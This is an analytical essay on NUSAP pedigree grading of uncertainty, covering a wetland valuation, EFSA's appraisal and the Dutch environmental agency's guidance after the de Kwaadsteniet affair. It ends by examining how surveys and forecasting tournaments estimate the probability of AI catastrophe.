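| Item | Value | Spread | Pedigree | Published grade | Recalculated grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp | $10 | ±10% | {3,3,3} | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Menhaden | $6 | ±20% | {2,2,2} | 0.5 | 0.50 |
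| Oyster | $8 | ±30% | {2,3,2} | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Blue crab | $1 | ±40% | {3,2,3} | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| All commercial fisheries | $25 | ±20% | | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| Trapping | $12 | ±30% | {2,2,2} | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Recreation | $3 | ±10% | {3,4,3} | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| Storm protection | $130 | ±20% | {2,3,2} | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Subtotal | $170 | ±20% | | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Option and existence value | $500 | ±50% | {1,0,1} | 0.2 | 0.17 |
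| Total, willingness to pay | $700 | ±40% | | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Total, energy method | $700 | ±25% | {3,2,1} | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Average of the two methods | $700 | ±30% | | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Discount rate | 5% | ±50% | {1,3,1} | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| Present value per acre | $15,000 | ±80% | | 0.4 | 0.40 |

All the dollar figures except the last are per acre per year, in 1983 dollars.

The subtotal has a fairly good grade of 0.6, mostly because of storm protection. Adding the option and existence value lowers the grade to 0.3, because that item has a grade of only 0.2 and makes up about three quarters of the new total: (170 × 0.6 + 500 × 0.2) ÷ 670 = 0.30. The energy method also gives about $700, and the average of the two methods' grades is 0.4. Because the two totals are almost identical, the full 50% bonus applies and raises the grade to 0.6.

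The last step divides a yearly value by the discount rate, the rate at which people value future money less than present money. This gives the present value, which is what a constant stream of benefits is worth today. Nobody knew the right discount rate, so its grade is only 0.4, and under the weak-link rule the present value also gets 0.4.

Three published values don't match the recalculation. The shrimp scores add up to 9 out of 12, or 0.75, which the paper gives as 0.7 in the table and 0.6 in the text. Blue crab scores 8 out of 12, which rounds to 0.7, but the table gives 0.6. And 700 ÷ 0.05 is 14,000, not 15,000. These differences don't affect the outcome, because recalculating everything with unrounded grades gives the same combined grades to one digit, and $1,000 is small compared with a spread of ±80%.

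Under the rules, the present value lies between $3,000 and $27,000. Combining the extremes of the inputs instead gives a low of $490 ÷ 0.075, or about $6,500, and a high of $910 ÷ 0.025, or $36,400. So the rules put both ends of the range too low, and their top is about a quarter below the true one. With spreads this wide, it would have been better to calculate the two extremes directly.

The rise from 0.3 to 0.6 is the weakest step. Costanza and colleagues call the two estimates completely independent and unlikely to agree by chance. But without the $500 entry for option and existence value, the first method gives $170 and the second about $700, roughly four times as much. The ratio of the difference to the average spread is then slightly above 5, so the rule would give no bonus. The agreement therefore depends on an entry that scored 0 for data, the level the matrix assigns to pure guesses.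 The energy estimate had already been published when Costanza and colleagues made that entry. They may have taken the figure from the other studies without looking at the gap between the two estimates, but a reader can't check this from the paper.

The bonus doesn't change the final figure's grade here. Without it, the average of the two methods would have a grade of 0.4, the same as the discount rate, and the present value would still get 0.4.

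Grades are also meant to direct research to where it would most improve the result. The table does this quite well for the yearly value. A perfect study of shrimp would hardly change the grade, while a decent study of option and existence value would change it a lot. The table does less well for the present value, where the weakest input is the discount rate. People disagree about that rate partly because they disagree about how much the future should count, and more data would not settle that.

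### The diagnostic diagram

The calculation above has only ten inputs, so the problem is easy to spot, but a large model may have hundreds. Dutch researchers sort them with a diagnostic diagram, which plots how much each input affects the result against how low its grade is. Inputs that are both influential and weak fall in one corner, the danger zone. Weak inputs that hardly affect the result are less urgent. Influential inputs that are well founded are also less urgent, because more research would probably not narrow their spread.

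The wetland table contains enough data to draw a diagnostic diagram. If influence means an item's share of the spread in the first method's total, the option and existence value has an influence of 88% and a grade of 0.2, which puts it deep in the danger zone. Storm protection accounts for 9% of the spread and has a grade of 0.6. Trapping has a worse grade, 0.5, but accounts for about 1%. The other five items account for 2% between them, so their grades hardly matter here.

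Van der Sluijs and colleagues used the diagram on TIMER, the world energy model whose inputs their workshop of 19 experts had scored. TIMER has some 300 variables, and the researchers plotted 39 parameters. They took each parameter's influence from a sensitivity analysis, which varies a model's inputs to see how far the output moves. Three of the 39 lay near the danger zone, few enough for a modelling team to examine closely.

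In another application, Dutch assessors scored the country's emission inventory, which consists of 419 combinations of source and activity. They found low validation scores and identified three problem sources. If most entries in an inventory lack an independent check, the validation scores do little to rank them, but they show that the total has had little outside checking. Averaging the scores across all criteria can hide this, as it did for the paint sales figures.

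The diagram has two limits. It shows only the model's inputs, so it will not reveal a missing mechanism or a wrong equation. That is why Kloprogge and colleagues list a calculation's assumptions separately. If influence is measured as a share of the total spread, the diagram also relies on each input's stated spread. A low grade is a reason to doubt that spread as well as the number. An expert who is overconfident about a badly understood input will state too narrow a range, making the input look less influential than it is. Analysts can partly correct for this by testing the lowest-graded inputs over wider ranges than the experts gave.

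### What counts as influence

A trial at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, shows how much depends on the meaning of influence. In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) tried many methods on an old assessment of European children who ate chocolate made with Chinese milk powder that contained melamine, an industrial chemical that can damage the kidneys. The question was whether the heaviest consumers might exceed the safe daily intake, and by how much.

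Seven assessors scored three inputs: the safe intake, chocolate consumption, and the concentration of melamine in the powder. They scored strength on four criteria and influence on a separate scale. The safe intake had the highest median strength. Chocolate consumption had the lowest, with median scores of 1 for both proxy and validation. The assessors also judged that consumption influenced the result more than the melamine concentration did. The diagram therefore indicated that chocolate consumption was the main source of uncertainty.

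A sensitivity analysis of the same case gave a different order, with exposure most sensitive to the melamine concentration and less so to chocolate consumption. Benford and colleagues attribute apparent conflicts between their trials to the different assumptions behind each method, and they present the NUSAP scores only as an illustration because they had little time for the exercise. Still, the group found that its members could take "influence" to mean either how much the result moves when the input changes by a given amount, or that effect combined with how far the input might plausibly vary and how it interacts with other inputs.

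A child's exposure is the melamine concentration times the share of milk powder in the chocolate times the chocolate eaten, divided by body weight. Raising any of the first three inputs by 10% raises the result by 10%, so on the first reading all three are equally influential. On the second reading, the range of each input also matters. In another of the trials, the experts put the maximum concentration between 2,563 and 6,100 milligrams per kilogram, a factor of 2.4, and the maximum consumption between 50 and 100 grams a day, a factor of 2, so the concentration is slightly more influential. Factors that are multiplied together are always equally influential on the first reading, so a group grading them should agree to use the second before it scores anything.

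### Adding up ranks

The main objection to this arithmetic is that pedigree scores are ordinal, meaning that 3 is better than 2 and 2 is better than 1, but nothing fixes how much better. The step from a rule of thumb to modelled data may be larger or smaller than the step from modelled data to field data. Adding the scores and dividing by the maximum treats all the steps as equal, and so does the weighted average used for a sum.

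The choice of labels can change the ranking. Suppose one number scores {4,1,1} and another scores {2,2,2}. Both add up to 6 out of 12, a grade of 0.5. Replacing the labels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 keeps their order, and would make sense if the top scores were much harder to earn. The first number then ranks higher, with 10 out of 24 against 6. The labels 0, 3, 5, 6, 7 would make sense if the largest gain came from leaving the bottom score. With these, the second number ranks higher, with 15 out of 21 against 13. The wording of the matrix is compatible with all three sets of labels.

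Benford and colleagues make the same objection more generally, arguing that taking the mean of ordinal scores is not valid and that rules for carrying such scores through an assessment have no valid theoretical basis. The median, or middle score, may be acceptable for summarising several experts' scores on one scale, since finding it requires only an order, but they doubt that it makes sense across different criteria. They also prefer words to numbers as labels, because readers are more likely to mistake "uncertainty: 3" for a quantity than "high".

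The weak-link rule is less vulnerable to this criticism than some of the other 1992 rules. Finding the lower of two grades needs only an order, so the rule would survive any relabelling that keeps the order, provided that the grades did not come from adding up scores. An analyst could avoid adding scores by applying the rule to each criterion separately. The product of a number with pedigree {3,1,2} and a number with pedigree {2,3,3} would then have the pedigree {2,1,2}. This gives three scores instead of one, but it is easier to defend.

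Costanza and colleagues anticipated the objection by introducing the grade as an index, not a measurement. They say nobody should embed it in "complex, hyperprecise mathematical manipulations". They also say others can change the details if the rules prove too harsh in practice, as long as some standard grading procedure remains.

This defence works for coarse conclusions. Repeating the wetland calculation with the labels 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 lowers the present value's index from 0.4 to about 0.25, but the option and existence value is still the worst input and the discount rate is still the weak link. The defence is less convincing for small differences, such as 0.4 against 0.5, which the choice of labels could produce or remove. It also fits poorly with the corroboration rule, which treats an index as a quantity by raising it by exactly 50%.

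### Turning scores into probability distributions

Analysts in life-cycle assessment, the field that adds up a product's environmental burdens, instead convert pedigree scores into spread. Corlay, Pelcat and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *All LCA models are wrong. Are some of them useful?* When there are no measurements to estimate a spread from, an expert scores the data on reliability, completeness, and how well they match the product in time, place and technology. Each score corresponds to an uncertainty factor. The analyst combines the factors into a probability distribution for the input, usually a lognormal one, which is skewed and has no negative values. The field's main databases and software packages have this procedure built in.

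Once the scores have been converted into distributions, the grades need no special arithmetic. A computer draws a random value from each input's distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. A low score widens its input's distribution, and the simulation carries the extra width through sums, products and differences between nearly equal numbers, without a weak-link rule or exceptions.

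The difficulty then lies in choosing the factors, such as how much wider a distribution should be when the data come from another continent or from a factory that is ten years older. If the factors are wrong, the final range will be wrong too, even though it looks like an ordinary statistical result. Corlay and colleagues stress that the pedigree matrix is itself a model, with its own assumptions and errors, and that people may use it outside its proper scope. The team behind ecoinvent, a widely used database, acknowledges that the approach still needs improvement and validation, including comparison with uncertainties estimated from real measurements. Widening a distribution also doesn't correct bias. If the older factory was dirtier than the current one, the estimate is too high, and widening the range leaves its centre roughly where it was.

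Converting scores into spread also loses NUSAP's separation between the two. Dos Santos Ilha, Boix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of the environmental impacts of the Cherenkov Telescope Array Mid-Sized Telescope*, estimated the impacts of building a telescope on La Palma and running it for 30 years. To assess the uncertainty, they recorded the quality and representativeness of the ecoinvent data for each item, and they calculated 95% ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. They estimated greenhouse gas emissions at 2,660 ± 274 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a spread of about 10% of the value. Their estimate for freshwater toxicity was 17.2 ± 352 in that category's units, a spread about 20 times the value. For water use it was 0.321 ± 118 million cubic metres, a spread more than 360 times the value.

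Dos Santos Ilha and colleagues explain the very large ranges as an inherent feature of the database. A reader can see that the toxicity figure is close to worthless, but not how much of the ±352 is real variation between mines, steelworks and power stations and how much is poor data about them. Research could reduce only the part due to poor data. A grade beside the spread would give her some idea of how large each part is. The ± sign is also a poor choice, because it suggests that the telescope might remove a large amount of toxicity from the water. It would be better to express such spreads as "a factor of" some number.

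### EFSA's verdict on NUSAP

Benford and colleagues then compared some twenty methods for handling uncertainty, from plain verbal description to advanced statistics. They graded each method from A (strong) to E (weak) on ten criteria, using a table that describes in words what each letter means. In effect, they drew up a pedigree matrix for methods and applied it to NUSAP. They report the ten letters without combining them into a total, which is consistent with their view of ordinal scales.

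NUSAP gets an E, its lowest grade, for the meaning of its output, because a strength score doesn't show a decision-maker the range of possible answers or how likely each one is. It gets a D for subjectivity, since it relies on experts' judgments on ordinal scales, and a C for theoretical basis. It gets a B for transparency and another for how easily non-specialists can understand it, and it takes hours or days. The most elaborate simulation method has nearly the opposite profile, with an A for the meaning of its output and an E for the expertise required, because it needs a professional statistician.

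Benford and colleagues differ most from the 1992 paper on combining uncertainties. Costanza and colleagues designed their rules to carry a number's grade through a calculation. In a list of what NUSAP can contribute, Benford and colleagues answer "No" for combining uncertainties, and they advise assessors to use it together with other methods. They value its ability to rank. The diagnostic diagram can show which inputs deserve a proper quantitative analysis, and the pedigree scores can describe uncertainties that nobody has managed to quantify.

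The seven assessors in their trial also understood the matrix's criteria and scales differently, and the group concluded that people need precise definitions and training before they score. In an earlier pilot, EFSA's panel on biological hazards found that NUSAP helped it identify and evaluate sources of uncertainty systematically, but that its experts needed training to deal with the wording of the scales.

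In a related trial, seven assessors rated the melamine uncertainties on a four-step scale, saw each other's ratings, discussed them and rated again. Their first ratings of the melamine concentration covered three of the four steps, and after discussion all seven chose "medium to high". The records don't show whether the assessors had learned something or had only moved towards the majority. But because the organisers kept both rounds of ratings, readers can see that the agreement came after the discussion.

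The appraisal concludes that EFSA should test NUSAP in a series of case studies and develop a common terminology for it, and that assessors can meanwhile use the method to decide which uncertainties to quantify and to describe the ones they leave out.

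## How the Dutch environmental agency took it up

The Dutch environmental agency made NUSAP part of its official guidance on uncertainty after a public scandal over its own figures. This was more than a decade before EFSA published its appraisal.

### The de Kwaadsteniet affair

Hans de Kwaadsteniet was a senior statistician at RIVM, the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment. On 20 January 1999 the newspaper *Trouw* published an article in which he argued that society had a right to honest information and that RIVM did not provide it. An interview with him led to the front-page headline "Environmental Institute Lies and Deceives". *Simulation Uncertainty and the Challenge of Postnormal Science* (Petersen, 2006) recounts that de Kwaadsteniet had tried for years to convince his superiors that the institute's environmental branch relied too much on computer models and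 too little on measurements.

His complaint, which was narrower than the headline, was that the figures in RIVM's yearly report on the state of the environment looked more accurate than they were. He said that too many came from models that nobody had compared rigorously with observations, mostly because sufficiently detailed observations did not exist. He thought the models' speed, clarity and internal consistency misled the people who used them. Of the five criteria, his complaint concerns validation.

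The institute suspended him immediately. It said that it spent a significant part of its environmental research budget on observations, that it gave no policy recommendations when the uncertainties were too large, and that it had not left uncertainties out on purpose. It also promised to publish them in future editions. Two weeks after the article, its environmental director, Klaas van Egmond, defended models in the same newspaper as "condensed knowledge". He argued that nobody could connect sources of pollution with their effects without them, and that politicians have to decide on issues like climate change long before the research is complete.

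Both men could be right, because a model can be necessary even if it hasn't been checked. Van Egmond had a good case for using models, while de Kwaadsteniet's main point was about how much confidence to claim for their results.

The week after the article, the Argos radio programme *Betrouwbaarheid beleidsonderbouwend onderzoek* presented De Kwaadsteniet's criticism alongside cases in which research results had suited whoever was paying for them. In one, the transport minister had sent parliament favourable forecasts for a new freight railway, and the institute that made them turned out to have another forecast that was 20% lower. De Kwaadsteniet's charge that models lacked checks thus became part of a debate about whether officials were distorting figures, a separate problem that needs a different remedy.

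### What parliament asked for

The affair reached the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, within days. Before a debate on 9 March, RIVM published a report on the margins of uncertainty in its figures, and its supervisory committee recommended improvements. Members of six parties proposed an outside check on each yearly report, either a statement by an independent environmental accountant or a public letter from the supervisory committee on the research methods, the testing of the model and the margins of reliability.

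The environment minister, Jan Pronk, preferred the letter. He said RIVM was already, in effect, the government's environmental accountant, so the other option meant asking one accountant to audit another, with no obvious place to stop. He also said the institute was free to choose between calculating and measuring, but a shortage of money pushed it to calculate a little more and measure a little less. This partly supports de Kwaadsteniet, because it means the balance he objected to was not a purely scientific choice.

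One member told the house that a court had ordered RIVM to take de Kwaadsteniet back, and that de Kwaadsteniet had since been offered a new post with a proposed contract that included a duty of silence. Pronk declined to discuss the employment dispute, which fell under the health ministry. In a letter of 19 April, *Brief van de Minister van Volkshuisvesting, Ruimtelijke Ordening en Milieubeheer* (Tweede Kamer, 1999), he told members that RIVM had promised to carry out the committee's recommendations and would appoint a confidential adviser for staff. He also said he would press for reliability margins in the yearly report. According to Petersen, RIVM got extra money for monitoring in return for more regular outside reviews and better communication of uncertainty. Later that year RIVM submitted its main models to an outside scientific review and held a public symposium about them.

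None of these measures gave analysts practical instructions for their daily work. In 2000 the environmental branch, by then called MNP and later PBL, identified the lack of systematic treatment of uncertainty as one cause of the affair. It commissioned a guidance document from its own staff, Utrecht University and an international group of experts.

### The guidance and its layers

Van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues (2003) wrote the longest volume of the first edition, *RIVM/MNP Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication*. The volume's twelve authors include Funtowicz and Ravetz, who invented NUSAP. Petersen, Janssen and colleagues (2013) wrote the second edition, *Guidance for uncertainty assessment and communication*, which revises the two shortest parts and leaves the longer volumes unchanged. Its seven authors include Ravetz but not Funtowicz.

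The guidance comes in layers, so that a small project does not have to carry the full apparatus.

| Layer | What the analyst gets |
|---|---|
| Mini-checklist | Six statements about the study, each to mark "mostly", "partly" or "hardly" |
| Quickscan questionnaire | Open questions behind each statement, with hints and suggested actions |
| Detailed guidance | A longer analysis of the problem, the parties and the methods, with a glossary |
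| Tool catalogue | Descriptions of methods for assessing uncertainty |
| Guide for uncertainty communication | Advice on presenting uncertainty to different readers |

How much of the guidance to use depends on the resources available and on how much the uncertainty matters. When both are small, the mini-checklist is enough. When both are large, Petersen and colleagues recommend all the layers except the tool catalogue, which analysts consult as questions come up. A team with few resources and a serious uncertainty gets the checklist, the questionnaire and the communication guide, but not the detailed guidance. This is realistic, though such a project is the most likely to need the detailed guidance.

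The six statements correspond to six questions: how to frame the problem, whom to involve, which indicators to use, whether the knowledge base is adequate, which uncertainties matter, and how to communicate them. Only the last two are about uncertainty in the usual sense. The first four are included because earlier choices affect what can go wrong later. For example, a team that leaves a pollutant out of its study will not produce an error bar for it.

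The second question partly addresses a weakness of the ozone workshop, where experts had to guess what absent stakeholders would have assumed. The detailed guidance offers a "snowball" procedure for finding stakeholders. The analyst asks the people involved in a problem to name others, including people they disagree with, then asks those people the same question, and stops when hardly any new names come up. Van der Sluijs and colleagues admit that this tends to miss people who belong to no organisation.

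### Appraising a knowledge base

The fourth question is the closest to a pedigree. The checklist requires the team to specify the quality the study needs, the current state of knowledge, and the gap between them.

Suppose a province plans a stricter manure rule and wants to know whether nitrate in the groundwater under its farms will be below the legal limit of 50 milligrams per litre by 2035. The team's model predicts 46 milligrams.

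The analyst first decides how good the number needs to be, which depends on its use. Because the prediction is only 4 milligrams below the limit, an underestimate of more than 4 milligrams would reverse the answer. If the model had predicted 20 milligrams, a much cruder model would have been good enough.

She then reports that the province has twelve years of readings from 30 wells, and that the model typically misses them by about 8 milligrams. The modellers tuned the model on those same wells, so the comparison is not independent and the error for 2035 is probably larger. The quickscan questionnaire also asks about controversies that matter for policy. Here, a farmers' union objects that most of the wells are on unusually sandy land.

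She could summarise this by scoring the prediction on the five criteria: 3 for proxy, 2 for empirical basis, 3 for method, 2 for validation and 2 for theoretical understanding. The total is 12 out of 20, or 0.6, which would be respectable for a report that only warned of a nitrate problem. But the province wants to know whether the figure will be above or below 50, and the evidence can't show that, because the error is at least 8 and the tolerance is 4.

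The team then has to decide what to do about it. New wells would take years to produce useful readings. Refitting the model without ten of the wells and testing it on those ten would take a few weeks and give a more realistic error estimate, though perhaps a larger one. The team could also change the question and report how much lower nitrate would be with the rule than without it. An error shared by both calculations would cancel out, but a mistake in how the model treats manure would not. Petersen and colleagues advise teams to tell the client as early as possible when the knowledge base is inadequate, to adjust the study, and to record the decision.

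The guidance adds a comparison with the intended use to the NUSAP expression, because the same score of 0.6 can be enough for one use and too low for another. Petersen and colleagues set no minimum score, and the comparison remains a matter of judgment.

### The uncertainty matrix

For the fifth question, the analyst sorts the uncertainties in a table called the uncertainty matrix. Each row is a place where an uncertainty can arise: the context of the study, the data, the model, expert judgment or the outputs. The model row is subdivided to separate a wrong equation from a wrong input or a programming error. The columns cover four further dimensions.

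| Dimension | Classes |
|---|---|
| Level | Statistical uncertainty (a range with probabilities); scenario uncertainty (a range of "what if" outcomes without probabilities); recognised ignorance (no useful estimate) |
| Nature | Gaps in knowledge; variability in the system itself |
| Qualification of the knowledge base | Weak; fair; strong |
| Value-ladenness of choices | Small; medium; large |

She gives each source of uncertainty a number and a letter (A for crucial, B for average, C for moderate) and enters this code in the cells that apply. A second table holds a short description and the reasons. In the nitrate study, the amount of manure that farmers will spread in 2035 might be A1. She would enter it in the row for model inputs, under scenario uncertainty, because nobody can attach well-founded probabilities to future farm policy, and mark its knowledge base as weak. Measurement error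 in the wells might be C2, entered in the row for data as statistical uncertainty with a strong knowledge base. A source can appear in several cells, because part of it may be statistical while another part is ignorance.

Petersen and colleagues took the first three dimensions (location, level and nature) from an earlier typology and gave the other two dimensions their own columns. The knowledge-base column serves as a simplified pedigree. They suggest judging the knowledge base by its empirical, theoretical and methodological support and its acceptance inside and outside the peer community, which are similar to the pedigree criteria. If three classes are too coarse, the analyst can use the tool catalogue to carry out a full pedigree analysis. The catalogue's tools include NUSAP, sensitivity analysis and checklists.

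An analyst can also apply this column to a statement about uncertainty, asking how well founded a 95% range is as well as the number in the middle. Participants in the ozone workshop found a problem of this kind when they questioned the assumption that a single input accounted for all the uncertainty.

The questionnaire includes an exercise to help uncover what nobody has thought of, since sorting alone won't. The team imagines that some years from now the problem has turned out much worse than expected. The team then looks for a plausible explanation and considers whether to revise its earlier judgments.

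Petersen uses the matrix to criticise a probability published in 2001 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The IPCC judged it "likely", meaning a 66 to 90% chance, that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. This conclusion relied on climate simulations because nobody can run controlled experiments on the whole climate. Petersen argues that statistics covered only part of the uncertainty, and that the lead authors also made qualitative judgments about how good the models were. They had no vocabulary for separating these judgments from the statistics, so outsiders could hardly see how much the judgments had influenced the result.

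In NUSAP terms, the IPCC had merged a pedigree into a probability. A reader who saw "66 to 90%" could not tell whether better statistics or better models would change it. Separate entries would have shown this, but readers would have had to interpret two things instead of one.

### High stakes and high uncertainty

The guidance also draws on post-normal science, Funtowicz and Ravetz's approach to problems with high stakes and great uncertainty. For such problems, they want an extended peer community, which includes people beyond the scientists concerned, to help judge the quality of the knowledge. The detailed guidance scores decision stakes and systems uncertainty separately and gives advice for each combination of scores.

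| Decision stakes | Systems uncertainty | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Treat the problem as mostly technical; report inexactness and unreliability |
| Low | High | Report unreliability and ignorance; involve stakeholders as a precaution |
| High | Low | Look at legal, moral and institutional uncertainties; bring stakeholders together over solutions |
| High | High | Report value-ladenness and ignorance; work closely with an extended peer community |

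The scores help decide which kinds of uncertainty deserve the most effort and who should take part. They don't measure how good any number is. The analyst assigns the scores and may have reasons to prefer a quiet technical study, so Van der Sluijs and colleagues suggest that teams repeat parts of the exercise from each stakeholder's viewpoint. They also warn that rigid use of the guidance could create a false sense of security.

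### What changed at the agency

In an early account of the results, Petersen reported that the agency had made the guidance part of its quality assurance for all projects and that a growing share of its advisers had learned the method in courses. He saw more reflection in its modellers' choices and more attention to uncertainty in its reports. He thought the agency had probably become less vulnerable to another affair like de Kwaadsteniet's, but said that this remained to be seen.

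Petersen's account is useful because he worked at the agency and could watch the change happen, but it is weak evidence of how large the change was. He had helped write the guidance, and he gives no figures for how many projects used which parts. His example of a tool proving useful is the pedigree study of the TIMER energy model, which dates from 2002. He says the guidance was released in December of that year, so the study shows that the tool could help modellers set priorities, but not that the guidance changed their habits.

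In a later, more cautious assessment, *Post-Normal Science in Practice at the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency* (2011), Petersen, Cath and colleagues describe the change as a move away from a technocratic model of advice, in which experts supply the facts and politicians act on them, and towards post-normal science. They say the agency began this move "unwittingly", since it had set out to repair how it handled uncertainty after a scandal, and the people it asked for advice included the founders of post-normal science. In 2007 it added guidance on stakeholder participation to its guidance on uncertainty.

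In 2011, about eight years after the guidance came out, Petersen and colleagues judged that the change was still at an early stage. They also reported several paradoxes that the agency encountered when it put these ideas into practice. Three of the five had written one of the two guides and had little reason to understate its success, which makes their caution more persuasive.

A tension in the guidance may help explain the slow pace. The guidance was meant to stimulate reflection and was deliberately not written as a protocol, but the agency made it part of quality assurance, which has to verify that people have done something. A manager can check whether a team has ticked six boxes more easily than whether it has thought hard about them. A pedigree score with a written reason is easier to inspect, because someone else can disagree with the reason.

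Kunseler, a co-author of the 2011 assessment, wrote her doctoral dissertation, *Government expert organisations in-between logics* (2017), on how the agency produces knowledge together with outsiders. Petersen supervised it. In September 2025, PBL's *Gedetailleerde leidraad*, a web edition of the detailed guidance, was still online under the agency's present name, though this doesn't show how many of its analysts still use it.

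## Grading catastrophe probabilities from surveys and forecasting tournaments

The Dutch assessors mostly graded quantities that someone could in principle have measured, such as the amount of solvent that evaporates from paint. The five criteria fit a catastrophe probability less well, and nobody seems to have published a NUSAP or pedigree grading of one. The scores given here to surveys and tournaments, and later to probabilities built from premises and to timeline figures, are therefore illustrations, and another scorer would change some of them.

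### The scoring convention

Each figure gets a score on each of the five criteria, in the order and wording of the standard matrix, with a reason for each score. Where two careful people could read the wording differently, the score is a range, such as 1–2. These ranges are guesses about how far scorers would disagree, because no panel has scored these figures. The grade is then also a range, calculated once from the lower scores and once from the higher ones. Grades have two decimals so that readers can check the arithmetic, though the second decimal means little.

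The same figure can get different pedigree scores depending on what it is used to measure. Suppose a survey finds that the median AI researcher puts the chance of human extinction at 5%. That figure could score well as a measure of what researchers think, because the pollsters asked them directly and got many answers, but it is much weaker as a measure of the chance of extinction. People who quote such figures in policy debates usually mean the chance itself, so the scores apply to that use.

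The proxy score requires a more specific use for the estimate, so the scores below are for a hypothetical ministry that wants to know the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

### Asking AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), went to people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues. About 15% of them, or 2,778 people, responded. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation did not mention risk, respondents received $50, and the researchers had tested the questions on people who thought aloud while answering.

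Grace and colleagues asked each respondent to estimate the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", using one of three questions assigned at random.

| Stated cause and deadline | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
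| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

The first two rows are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so that outcome can't be more likely through loss of control than through all causes together. Yet researchers asked the narrower question gave higher answers, and the same reversal appeared in the 2022 round. The gap between the two means in 2023 is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

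The deadline lowered the mean by only about two points and left the median unchanged. Either the researchers expected nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

Grace and colleagues cite a far larger wording effect from another study, in which college graduates gave answers almost a million times lower when the question came with example odds of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%, and that researchers who have thought most about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. This is a fair defence of the 5% as a report of what people believe, but how well founded that belief is remains a separate question.

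The latest round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives 19,874 invitations, a 10% response rate and 1,580 respondents in the analysis. The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The doubling overstates the change in responses. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the wording. In 2024 the share was 51% across all three wordings combined, a rise of at most ten points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift can move the median from one round number to the next.

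Survey results depend on who answers as well as on the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to nearly the same question from the audience at a Harvard event, whose mean answer beforehand was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, the question included the word "unimpeded", and more than two years of AI progress separated them from the 2023 respondents. It isn't known how much each of these factors affected the result.

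### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 80 experts on various risks to humanity. They made forecasts on 172 questions.

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a procedure closer to a Dutch scoring workshop than to a poll. Participants deliberated in four stages over four months, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

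*Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account from You On AI Field Guide, gives the AI experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 as 12% and the superforecasters' as about 2%. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For extinction, the AI experts' median was a few percent and the superforecasters' about 0.4%. Neither group changed the other's estimates much.

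### A standing panel

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts work in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, and they answer new questions roughly every month. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, from May and June 2026, which also included superforecasters and members of the public.

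The panel considered the same kind of catastrophe as the tournament, but under stated scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
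| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises the difference as roughly fivefold. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than 12.

A reader who doesn't know which scenario will come true needs a single figure, which can be roughly estimated from the panel's other answers. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in the middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is between 4% and 8%. This result is good only for a rough comparison, because it combines average scenario probabilities with median risks, and because a commenter on the post argues that the institute misreported the answers behind those probabilities.

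### Different disasters in the same column

Most of these figures circulate as "the probability of AI doom", but they describe different events once their units are written out. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds to the variety with statements by individual researchers, including Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic; Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI; and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

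| Who | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | 10% | Extinction or similarly lasting disempowerment | None | None |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | 12% | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | None |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 10% | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Rapid progress by 2030 |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction | Within the next decade | None stated |
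| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Williams (reported) | 70% | Extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

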